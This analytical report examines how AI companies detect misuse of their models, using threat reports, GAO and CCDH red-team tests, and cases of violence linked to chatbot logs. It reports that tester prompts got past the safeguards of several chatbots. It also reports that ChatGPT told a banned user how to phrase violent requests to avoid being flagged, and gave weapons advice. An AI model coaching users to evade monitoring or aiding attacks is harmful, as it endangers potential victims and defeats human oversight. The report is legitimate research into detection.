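Anthropic separately linked Politology to a Russian-speaking Claude user in the Central African Republic. The user wrote scripts for a local radio station and had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. If both links are right, the same organisation was using models from two American companies on two continents, which neither company could have seen from its own logs.

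Operators who want to hide their origins from the public may have to tell the model what to hide. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The operators connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which conceal a user's IP address. But their prompts, which readers of the finished English posts never saw, were in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that the operators were Russian.

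Outsiders could have discovered much of the institute's fraud without OpenAI's help. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* added that the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. The evidence that people in Russia were promoting the institute came from the logs, although OpenAI could not determine how those people were connected to the real people in Israel who also seemed to represent it.

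Clues about origin are sometimes weaker. In one of the February 2026 cases, users claimed in emails to work for a Hong Kong consultancy. OpenAI doubted this because they wrote in Simplified Chinese characters, and Hong Kong normally uses Traditional ones. The suspicion is reasonable, but many people from mainland China work in Hong Kong.

### What scammers told ChatGPT

Some criminals made little effort to hide from the provider. OpenAI's February report also describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. In a few cases its workers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

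The network had ChatGPT produce daily reports on its victims. Each entry identified the victim and the staff assigned, and gave a "kill" value, which was the amount the scammers hoped to take in a final payment. A bank might see one customer sending money to a stranger and have no way of knowing about the other victims. The authorities could use a list like this to warn people who still had money to lose.

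The reports suggested that the network dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these figures, but the scammers used the records to run their business, so they had reason to keep them accurate.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a second Cambodian fraud network, where users also kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape. Criminal groups in South-East Asia have trapped many people in scam compounds, so some of the users may have been victims themselves. Someone reading the logs can see what an account did but may not be able to tell whether its user was forced to do it.

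OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to the authorities and other companies. The conversations mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars, though the company does not know the total.

### Where the first clue came from

Many of these reports don't say what prompted the investigation, so they are weak evidence that providers can find an unknown attacker from the logs alone.

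In some cases, the first clue came from outside the AI company. OpenAI began investigating the second Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp, where the scammers were talking to their targets. Anthropic found the radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project that had already reported on the station. The project also independently confirmed who was involved.

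OpenAI's investigation of the International Burke Institute began with AI-generated social media posts. It is unclear from the report whether the company first noticed them in its logs or online. The best example of a provider finding attackers through its own monitoring is GTG-1002, a group that had made an unusually large number of requests.

Providers have good reason to keep quiet about their methods, since attackers can read threat reports too. But this makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much automated screening, investigators and tips each contributed to detection. The man planning to attack a public building would be harder to detect. He might send only a few requests, and there would be no stolen data, fake website or defrauded customer to make another company suspicious.

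### How far the attacks had got

Anthropic argues that a provider can catch influence operations earlier than a social media company can, because operators use the model to choose targets and write material before they publish anything. This is plausible, and Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they found an audience. But some of the operations providers exposed in 2026 had already been publishing for a long time.

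The table uses the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, to measure the reach of influence operations. The scale runs from category 1, meaning the material stayed within one community on one platform, to category 6.

| Operation | Reported by | Activity before the report | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts about US technology and tariffs | OpenAI, June 2026 | Comments and cartoons on X, most with little or no response | 1 |
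| News sites run by a French advertising agency | Anthropic, September 2026 | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | 2 |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI, August 2026 | Posts on five platforms; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Lower end of 3 |
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | Anthropic, September 2026 | Daily broadcasts, repeated by local news outlets | 4 |
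| Iranian fake journalists | OpenAI, October 2026 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, from July 2025 to October 2026 | 4 |
| Social Research Center | OpenAI, October 2026 | False stories that prompted fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The French agency's sites had attracted few real readers, so Anthropic could fairly say that it had acted early, even after nearly 9,000 articles. The Social Research Center's operators had already affected public debate. Johnson reports that in May 2026, during protests in Bolivia, they released a fake recording in which a water company employee said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off La Paz's water supply. The government had to deny the claim. OpenAI published its findings five months later, though it may have banned the accounts sooner.

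Computer break-ins leave even less time. Anthropic's September report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One used a single stolen login token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work.

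A provider would have to notice the attacker and close the account within hours to prevent such a theft. In one case, an affiliate kept attacking for about three weeks with a key stolen from an Anthropic customer. Time to detection, or how long an attacker uses the model before the provider identifies the activity, may therefore matter as much as whether the provider catches the attacker.

A late ban can still protect later victims, especially when one group is working through a long list of targets. Anthropic published technical details of several attacks so that other organisations could check their own networks for the attackers' servers and malware. In the ShinyHunters cases, it also contacted victims to help them limit the damage. These steps could alert victims who hadn't yet noticed the theft, though they wouldn't recover stolen data.

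Banned attackers can also come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation that probably came from Russia. The operators used ChatGPT to write prompts for making videos, apparently with other companies' models. OpenAI could see the prompts in its logs but could not close the operators' accounts with those companies.

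## What share of AI-assisted attackers do providers detect?

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of AI-assisted attackers providers detect, and the companies may not know either. A provider's detection rate is the number of attackers it identifies divided by the number who used its model. Threat reports cover only some of the attackers identified, and the total number is hard to establish because the attackers a provider missed look like ordinary users in its logs.

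OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 operations by October 2025, but its detection rate can't be calculated from that count alone. The rate would be about 80% if 50 operations had used its models, and about 1% if 4,000 had.

Criminologists estimate how many crimes go unreported to the police by asking a random sample of people whether they have been victims. A similar survey would work badly for AI-assisted attacks, because the victim of a break-in may not know it happened and would rarely know whether the intruder had used Claude.

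It isn't obvious what to count. One ChatGPT user OpenAI exposed in February 2026 was editing reports on a Chinese campaign that seemed to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI could count this as one user or one operation. Any other staff who had ChatGPT accounts also belong in the denominator, but not those who used only Chinese models on local machines.

### What threat reports leave out

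Anthropic writes that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The cases are therefore a poor guide even to the attackers Anthropic caught, although choosing them this way is sensible for warning other companies about new methods. Anthropic would have little reason to include a petty fraudster whom a classifier caught within an hour, so the published cases may make detection look slower than it usually is.

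Threat reports also tend to omit the figures that would help outsiders judge how well detection works. Attackers could use only some of these figures.

| Figure | What the public could learn | What attackers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Total flags | How much material reviewers have to check | Very little |
| False positives | How many harmless users come under suspicion | Very little |
| Time to detection | Whether bans come before the harm | How long they can expect an account to last |
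| Source of the first lead | Whether logs can expose an unknown attacker | Which of their habits gave them away, if the provider describes single cases |
| Users who return after a ban | Whether bans stop people or only delay them | How easy it is to come back |

The best argument for secrecy is that publishing the details of individual cases could do harm. If a provider revealed that it had caught a group because the members shared a credit card, the next group would use several cards. Details could also interfere with a police investigation or expose a victim.

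These arguments are weaker for yearly totals. Providers have some reason to withhold time to detection, because an attacker who read that half of all bans came within nine days might open a new account every week. But knowing that a third of investigations began with an outside tip would hardly help an attacker. Providers could also give the more sensitive totals to a regulator or an auditor in confidence.

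Providers also have self-interested reasons to stay silent. A provider that admitted to flagging 100,000 harmless users would get bad headlines. One that searched hard for attackers might report more of them than a careless competitor, which would make its product look more dangerous.

### The 832 banned accounts

The largest public dataset on people caught misusing a model comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on computer attacks. Automated safeguards found some of the accounts, and Anthropic's investigators found others.

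The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, which produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or potential harm. They added these parts instead of multiplying them, so that someone with working malware but no known victim would still get a meaningful score.

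The share of the accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Better detection could account for the whole increase. In the hypothetical example below, the provider starts with 1,200 attackers and catches a quarter of them. In the second half-year, either the number of higher-risk attackers more than doubles, or the attackers stay the same and the provider gets better at finding the higher-risk ones.

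| | First half | Second half: more dangerous attackers | Second half: better detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk attackers | 400 | 1,024 | 400 |
| Low-risk attackers | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Share of higher-risk attackers caught | 25% | 25% | 64% |
| Share of low-risk attackers caught | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Higher-risk accounts banned | 100 | 256 | 256 |
| Low-risk accounts banned | 200 | 200 | 200 |
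| **Higher-risk share of bans** | **33%** | **56%** | **56%** |
| **Overall detection rate** | **25%** | **25%** | **38%** |

The number of bans is the same in the last two columns, so someone who saw only the banned accounts could not tell whether there were more attackers or the provider had become better at detecting them. Both may well have happened.

Guru and colleagues have some evidence that attackers' behaviour changed. Between the two halves of the year, attempts to list the accounts on a network rose by 8.9% and automated theft of data rose by 6.2%, while building tools such as malware fell by 12% and phishing fell by 8.6%. Attackers usually need to be inside a network before they can list its accounts, so this looks like a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out. However, a provider that had learned to recognise intruders at work would see the same shift among the people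 it banned, even if attackers' behaviour had not changed.

The 832 accounts may also be unrepresentative. The researchers chose them from the accounts that Anthropic had investigated and banned for this kind of misuse, because these had enough detail to match to the catalogue. A long break-in carried out by an AI agent leaves far more detail than a few questions in a chat window. In the study, 80% of users had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This may be because attackers prefer it or because its records are easier to analyse.

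The risk scores, too, depend partly on the detection system, because they draw on Anthropic's safety classifiers. If the company improved a classifier during the year, that could have affected both which accounts it found and how dangerous they appeared.

One finding suggests that providers could easily miss some of the worst attackers. The espionage group GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. It differed in how it used an AI agent to link the steps of an attack. The group's sustained activity exposed it, and an equally skilled but more patient group might not have appeared in the data.

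Anthropic could partly separate the two explanations by running the same classifier over logs from both halves of the year, but it has probably deleted many of those logs.

A provider could also have experts read a random sample of accounts and count the attackers, including any that no system had flagged. This would take a lot of work because attackers are rare. If one account in 100,000 belonged to an attacker, the experts would have to read about a million accounts to find ten. They could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from accounts that a classifier rated mildly suspicious and then correcting for the uneven sampling, but they would still read many innocent people's conversations.

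### Testers who posed as attackers

Testers don't need to know how many real attackers there are if they pose as attackers themselves. If they open 100 accounts and use them to plan attacks, they know there are 100 "attackers" to find. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, ran a similar test on a very small scale in spring 2026. It mainly wanted to find out what the models would provide, so it learned only a little about whether the companies would notice.

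GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the tests. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. It randomly assigned the four most-used platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to the scenarios, two to each, and published the results with the platforms labeled A to D. The companies did not know about the tests in advance, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

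All four platforms produced plans in less than 12 hours. Each plan named a method and a location in or near a major city, and three of the four suggested a time. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, but the investigators got past all of them.

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, one of whom was a fire department's bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The checks revealed some mistakes, including a map with roads in the wrong places. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*, notes that GAO called a plan viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions", and that GAO did not test every step. The web summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* adds that the information was not new, but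 the platforms turned it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months.

The published results contain much less about detection. GAO's table combines denying requests, removing information and suspending the account in one row, which is ticked for all four platforms. The table therefore doesn't distinguish a refusal that no employee saw from a suspension.

Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that one platform locked GAO's account, but only after providing the information, and that another erased parts of a conversation about the grid, possibly by mistake. GAO's table has no row for reports to the police, and Raw Story doesn't mention any such reports.

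So at least one company closed an account. The investigators already had the plan by then, but that might still have been early enough to stop a real attack. A bomber would have had to buy materials and build the device, which would have given the police time to act if someone had told them.

If the lock counts as detection and the other three platforms did nothing similar, the detection rate was one in four. But four tests are too few to support an estimate. Even if they had been a random sample of attackers, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said the tests were not "a statistically significant sample".

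Walsh also told FedScoop that GAO had discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one company. The company's representatives said that about a third got harmless answers, a third were refused and the rest were redirected to something less harmful. About 100 refusals on dangerous subjects would be a strong warning sign for any system that tracked an account over time. Because GAO kept the results anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether this was the company that locked the account.

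The companies objected that GAO had no control group to show whether someone could have found the same material with a search engine. A control group would help measure how much the models helped, but not whether the companies noticed the tests. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reported that Google said the tests had used earlier models and that Anthropic said it could not verify the findings. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request.

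SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, objected that GAO had used a paid American account, which has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. The test may therefore not represent Grok's users as a whole. But an attacker can also buy a subscription and get the more lenient treatment, though this would leave payment details that could help police find them.

Anthropic told GAO that it uses several layers of protection because it assumes any single one can fail. Some of those layers, such as human review and bans, work after the model has answered. A test of detection would have to measure these later layers, but GAO's published summary covers them only in the row that combines them with refusals.

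A better test would use many free and paid accounts and keep them open for weeks. Some testers would ask for everything in one evening, while others would spread a few mild questions over a month. The testers would record when an employee first reviewed each account, when the company banned it and whether the company contacted the police. The police would need to know about the test in advance. The testers would also need harmless accounts, like those of crime novelists and penetration testers, to measure false positives. If a provider found 40 of 100 planted attackers, it would probably detect between 30% and 50% of attackers of that kind. The result would still depend on how well the testers imitated real attackers.

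An earlier, larger study tested ten chatbots but measured only their answers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN ran hundreds of tests between 5 November and 11 December 2025. According to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026), the researchers posed as teenagers and used the chatbots' default free versions. Their prompts covered school shootings, stabbings, political assassinations and bombings, and included clues to the supposed user's motives.

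Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude also discouraged the user from violence in 76% of its responses.

These figures cannot be used to calculate detection rates, because Perplexity might have flagged every test account while its chatbot kept answering, and Anthropic might have flagged none of the accounts that Claude refused. A high refusal rate also doesn't necessarily make attackers easier to detect. Refusals leave a suspicious record, but they may also send an attacker to another service after one question, before the account has much history.

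### Estimating the total from two lists

Another way to estimate how many attackers a provider misses is to compare its list with someone else's. Suppose a provider finds 40 attackers who used its model during a year. Security companies, journalists and the police find 20, and eight are on both lists.

The provider found eight of the 20 attackers that outsiders found, or 40%. If those 20 are typical, the provider probably found about 40% of all attackers. Its list has 40 attackers, so the total would be about 100. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap: 40 × 20 ÷ 8 = 100. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them and counting how many turn up in the next.

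With an overlap of only eight, luck has a large effect. The detection rate could plausibly be as low as 19%, which would mean about 210 attackers, or as high as 64%, which would mean about 63.

The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't change an attacker's chance of being on the other. But security companies and AI providers often exchange tips. Suppose the outsiders tell the provider about six of the 12 attackers it had missed. The provider's list grows to 46 and the overlap to 14, so the method now estimates 66 attackers and a detection rate of 70%. There are still 100 attackers, so the provider has actually found 46% of them.

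Careless attackers cause a similar error even without any tips. In the third row of the table below, half of the 100 attackers are careless. The provider catches 35 of these and the outsiders catch 18. Of the 50 careful attackers, the provider catches five and the outsiders catch two. About 13 attackers then appear on both lists, nearly all of them careless, and the method leaves out many of the careful ones.

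| Situation, with 100 real attackers | Provider finds | Outsiders find | On both lists | Estimated attackers | Estimated detection rate | Real detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 40 | 20 | 8 | 100 | 40% | 40% |
| Outsiders share six tips | 46 | 20 | 14 | 66 | 70% | 46% |
| Half of the attackers are careless | 40 | 20 | 13 | 62 | 65% | 40% |
| The provider stops 20 attackers early | 40 | 20 | 5 | 160 | 25% | 40% |

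The last row shows an error in the other direction. If a provider bans someone before he attacks anyone, there is no break-in for a security company to find, so he cannot appear on the outsiders' list. This method therefore underestimates the share of attackers a provider detects, and the error grows as the provider stops more attacks early.

Outsiders may also list people who never used the provider's model. A security company that examines stolen files or malware often can't tell which model an attacker used, if any. If five of the 20 had used a different company's model, the provider would have found eight of 15 (53%) instead of eight of 20 (40%).

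Matching the lists would also be difficult, because a provider identifies attackers by their accounts, whereas a security company may identify the same people by their malware or servers. Anthropic did link one Russian group, GTG-20006, to the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Microsoft had reported as CaptiveCrunch. That group would be on both lists, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the two companies had found it independently or through a shared tip.

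### Attacks that outsiders found first

In February 2026 Amazon's threat intelligence team reported that Russian-speaking criminals had broken into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls (devices that control traffic into a network) in over 55 countries. The attackers had used commercial AI services to plan the campaign and write their tools. Amazon found the tools and some AI-written attack plans on a server that the attackers had left open. It did not name the AI companies, so the public cannot tell whether any of them had already detected the attackers.

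The same month, the security company Gambit Security reported that a hacker had used Claude to steal a large amount of data from Mexican government agencies over about a month, starting in December 2025. Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved. This order suggests that Gambit noticed first, though an automated system at Anthropic may have flagged the hacker earlier without anyone acting on it.

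If Anthropic didn't know about the Mexican hacker until it received an outside tip, it failed to detect him for about a month. A count of banned accounts would still include him along with attackers Anthropic found unaided. It would also include the Cambodian scam network and the Central African radio operation, which came to light through outside tips too. To calculate how many attackers the logs reveal without help, a provider would have to count these cases separately.

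A few cases like these prove that providers miss some attackers for a while, but they don't establish how many. Outsiders find an attack when it damages something they are watching or when the attacker makes a mistake, such as leaving a server open. They don't find attackers who avoid both, and providers may not find them either.

The overlap method would help little with someone like the man planning to attack a public building, because no security company is looking for him. Unless a relative or friend becomes worried, he may not appear on the outsiders' list until the police search his phone after the attack.

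## Did chatbot logs give warning of violent attacks?

Chatbot logs gave warning of at least one violent attack. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Employees reviewed the account and banned it but did not tell the police. Eight months later, Van Rootselaar killed eight people.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported a Florida user who had apparently threatened violence, and police arrested both users. Three earlier attacks involved a chatbot, but it isn't publicly known whether the providers noticed anything in time.

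| Case | What the person told or asked the chatbot | Did the provider flag it beforehand? | Who received a warning? | What happened to the log afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion, January 2025 | Asked about explosives and evading the police | Not publicly known | Nobody, as far as is known | Investigators used it to trace the preparations |
| Florida State University shooting, April 2025 | Allegedly asked about weapons and timing | Not publicly known | Nobody, as far as is known | OpenAI gave police information about the account; Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI |
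| Finnish school stabbing, May 2025 | Worked on a manifesto and a plan for months | Not publicly known | Nobody, as far as is known | It became evidence of the preparations |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, February 2026 | Described gun violence; later reportedly discussed weapons and mass killings | Yes, on the first account; unknown for the second | Nobody outside OpenAI | Police and plaintiffs obtained records |
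| Darren Zhou, arrested May 2026 | Described plans to rape and kill his ex-girlfriend | Yes | The FBI, then the local sheriff's office | It supported charges to which he pleaded guilty |
| Carli Michelle Heller, arrested September 2026 | Allegedly threatened to shoot up a sheriff's office | Yes, according to the arrest report | Local police | It is the basis of a charge of making written threats |

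### What OpenAI has confirmed about Tumbler Ridge

In a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the ChatGPT account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. They had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. According to the letter, OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI also confirmed its staff had considered a referral.

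On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the town's secondary school, where she killed five pupils and an educator before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. The company's system for spotting banned users who return had missed her. O'Leary doesn't explain how employees found the account, but if they searched for her name, OpenAI probably already held enough information to connect it to the first one.

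OpenAI gave the second account to the police. A spokesman for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that the company had contacted the force after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). According to DW (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police beforehand.

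The Tumbler Ridge case is better evidence than most of the threat reports that logs can expose an unknown attacker. According to O'Leary, the first clue came from OpenAI's software, and the user was one person rather than a group making thousands of requests. The man planning to attack a public building might also be detectable if he wrote about violence as openly as the Tumbler Ridge user did.

Probably few users banned for violent conversations go on to kill anyone, so the flag can look more conclusive in hindsight than it was. But the debate among OpenAI's staff suggests this case stood out.

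The reviewers may also have been right that no attack was imminent, since it came eight months later. A provider that reports only imminent violence will leave out most early warnings, which give the police the most time to act. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account to the police.

It is hard to know what the police would have done with a referral. CP24 reported that they had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. They might have treated a report from OpenAI as one more worrying sign about someone they already knew. But they could have learned from it that she was now writing about gun violence, which would have been a good reason to check whether she had access to guns. According to the authorities, she took two guns from her home on the day of the attack.

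### What journalists and plaintiffs allege

Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to act, according to people familiar with the matter. The Wall Street Journal first reported the debate, and Shooting News Weekly's *OpenAI Didn’t Think Tumbler Ridge School Shooter’s Chatbot Activity Constituted an Imminent Threat* gives these details.

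Mother Jones (2026) reported that company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold, and that OpenAI later confirmed this sequence of events. Citing Canadian court filings, Bond (2026) made the stronger claim in *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT* that employees had recommended calling the police and the leaders had decided against it.

OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) covers lawsuits in which victims and their families accuse executives of acting to protect the company's reputation. According to one suit, OpenAI's system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". That phrase may be the name of a category that covers both violent fantasies and real plans. If so, the label alone wouldn't establish that the reviewers saw a plan.

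Mark Follman published the first public account of the conversations' contents in Mother Jones on 24 September 2026. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that Follman had read "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several people who knew about the case. The Canadian Press (2026) noted in *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* that Follman's article doesn't identify his sources.

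According to Follman, OpenAI shut down the first account after Van Rootselaar asked about mass-killing scenarios set in a real shopping mall. She then opened the second account and told ChatGPT about the ban. It explained why OpenAI had flagged her and suggested ways to phrase violent requests so that she would "never get flagged again". ChatGPT refused some of her later requests, but she often got an answer by repeating or rewording them.

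Follman also describes long fantasies about mass killings, talk of becoming notorious, and uploaded images of deadly violence and self-harm. On the day of the attack, she asked about the timing of past shootings.

If he is right about the ban, the user of the second account admitted there that OpenAI had already banned them for violent content. A provider could search for remarks like that without matching devices or payment details. Some of the people it found would be complaining about mistaken bans, so a reviewer would still have to compare the accounts.

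OpenAI declined to tell Follman whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, and has said only that it was not aware of the account until after the shooting. Its software may have flagged the account without any employee reading the flag, which would suggest that OpenAI had too few reviewers or ranked its cases badly. If there was no flag, the classifiers missed months of conversations about killing, perhaps because of the rewording.

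In November Mother Jones published a second article. Its main allegation, as summarised in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026), was that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on 3D-printed weapons accessories in the months before the attack. According to a passage quoted in *GVPanorama* (Armed with Reason, 2026), she also discussed homemade explosives and methods of suicide in the same period. If these reports are accurate, OpenAI had far more evidence than the few days of messages its staff debated in June 2025.

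Outsiders may soon be able to check much of this. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that a California judge had ordered the conversations made public. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) gives the release date as 8 December and says the judge allowed redactions of tactical advice and guidance on making weapons. She rejected OpenAI's request for blanket secrecy partly because the media had already published many of the messages. Her reasoning suggests that at least some of the published quotations match the records before the court.

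The logs may not show why OpenAI acted as it did, because that evidence would be in its internal messages and review notes. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered the company to produce documents related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

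### Attacks where the logs came to light later

Chatbot records from the three attacks in 2025 have so far served mainly as evidence of what the attackers did beforehand. Security Management briefly describes two of the attacks. Before a Tesla Cybertruck exploded in Las Vegas in January, the perpetrator used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and evading the police. In Finland, a 16-year-old spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan, then stabbed three female classmates in May.

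In the Finnish case, the provider had a long time to notice. A manifesto is also more revealing than a question about opening hours, because its author usually explains whom he hates and why. But Security Management mentions no flag or warning in either case.

Phoenix Ikner, who was 20, is the suspect in the shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and wounded five. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says records show that Ikner asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and when the campus would be busiest. Futurism reports that he also asked how the country would react to a shooting.

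Beside questions about ammunition and the public's reaction to a shooting, the question about busy times looks much worse than it would alone.

OpenAI told Bond that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find online. After the shooting, the company identified an account connected to the suspect and gave the information to the police. Bond reported that it was not known whether OpenAI's systems had flagged the account earlier.

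### Two users whom providers reported

Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Palm Beach County, Florida, began writing to ChatGPT about a breakup in March 2026. At first he described his ex-girlfriend's interests, the places she went, his jealousy and his hope of getting her back. He soon threatened to rape and kill her and then kill himself, and said he would kill her by the end of the month. The most detailed account is IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting.

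OpenAI reported Zhou to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave the county sheriff's office two months of his messages, in which he had begun to threaten her family as well. An officer who read them saw signs of repeated rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. The file contained only Zhou's messages, so the officer couldn't tell from it whether ChatGPT had helped Zhou or tried to calm him down.

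When the police checked on the woman, she told them that Zhou had been harassing her with calls, texts and social media messages since the breakup. She had saved many screenshots, so the referral led the police to a victim who already had much of the evidence on her phone. The police arrested Zhou that month.

Colton (2026) reported in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* that Zhou admitted aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. Lopez (2026) reported in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* that he was sentenced to eight years' probation. Under the plea deal, he avoided prison and a felony conviction.

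It is unclear how quickly OpenAI acted. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, dates the threat to March. If that is right, Zhou's deadline had passed more than a month before the sheriff's office received the messages.

Anthropic seems to have acted much faster in the case of Carli Michelle Heller, a 30-year-old from Bonita Springs, Florida. According to the arrest report cited in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026), she allegedly told Claude early on 26 September that she was about to shoot up the sheriff's office. About 20 hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance and that she had got a new gun.

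Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages, and the company alerted the police after its reviewers judged them serious. The police arrested Heller at home within four days of the first message. They may have moved quickly partly because the threat was against their colleagues.

This account is based on the arrest report. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not confirmed the case. The charge against Heller was still pending when journalists reported it in October.

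A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe says that the company flagged her stalker for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. A human team reviewed the account the next day, including chats that named people he was targeting. She alleges that OpenAI did not warn those people or keep him off ChatGPT. If she is right, OpenAI responded very differently to two men accused of stalking, although the flag category suggests that its first concern in her case was weapons.

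### Planning with a chatbot and confiding in it

People plan with a chatbot when they want to use its answers, for example to choose a weapon or improve a manifesto. They confide in it when they mainly want to tell someone what they feel or intend. The same conversation can contain both, but planning and confiding leave very different evidence.

Confiding violent intent to a chatbot is usually easier to detect than careful planning. Zhou's messages identified a victim and gave a deadline, and even a fairly crude classifier should flag a threat like that. A careful planner can ask about a building's opening hours without mentioning violence. But many people say violent things in anger and never act on them, so a provider that reported every such remark would send the police to many harmless people.

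Heller allegedly used Claude almost entirely to confide. The quoted passages contain no requests for help, and *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the sheriff's statement that she used the chatbot like a "diary". Her case is good evidence that writing threats to a hosted model can expose someone, but weak evidence that asking a model for practical help does.

Zhou's messages are harder to classify. He started by talking about heartbreak, and the officer thought he later rehearsed an attack. The chatbot's replies are missing, so it is impossible to tell whether it gave him anything useful.

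The Las Vegas and Finnish attackers were closer to planning, and so was the Florida suspect, if Uthmeier's account is correct. Van Rootselaar apparently did both. Follman's reporting suggests that she became harder to detect after the ban because she had learned to disguise what she wanted.

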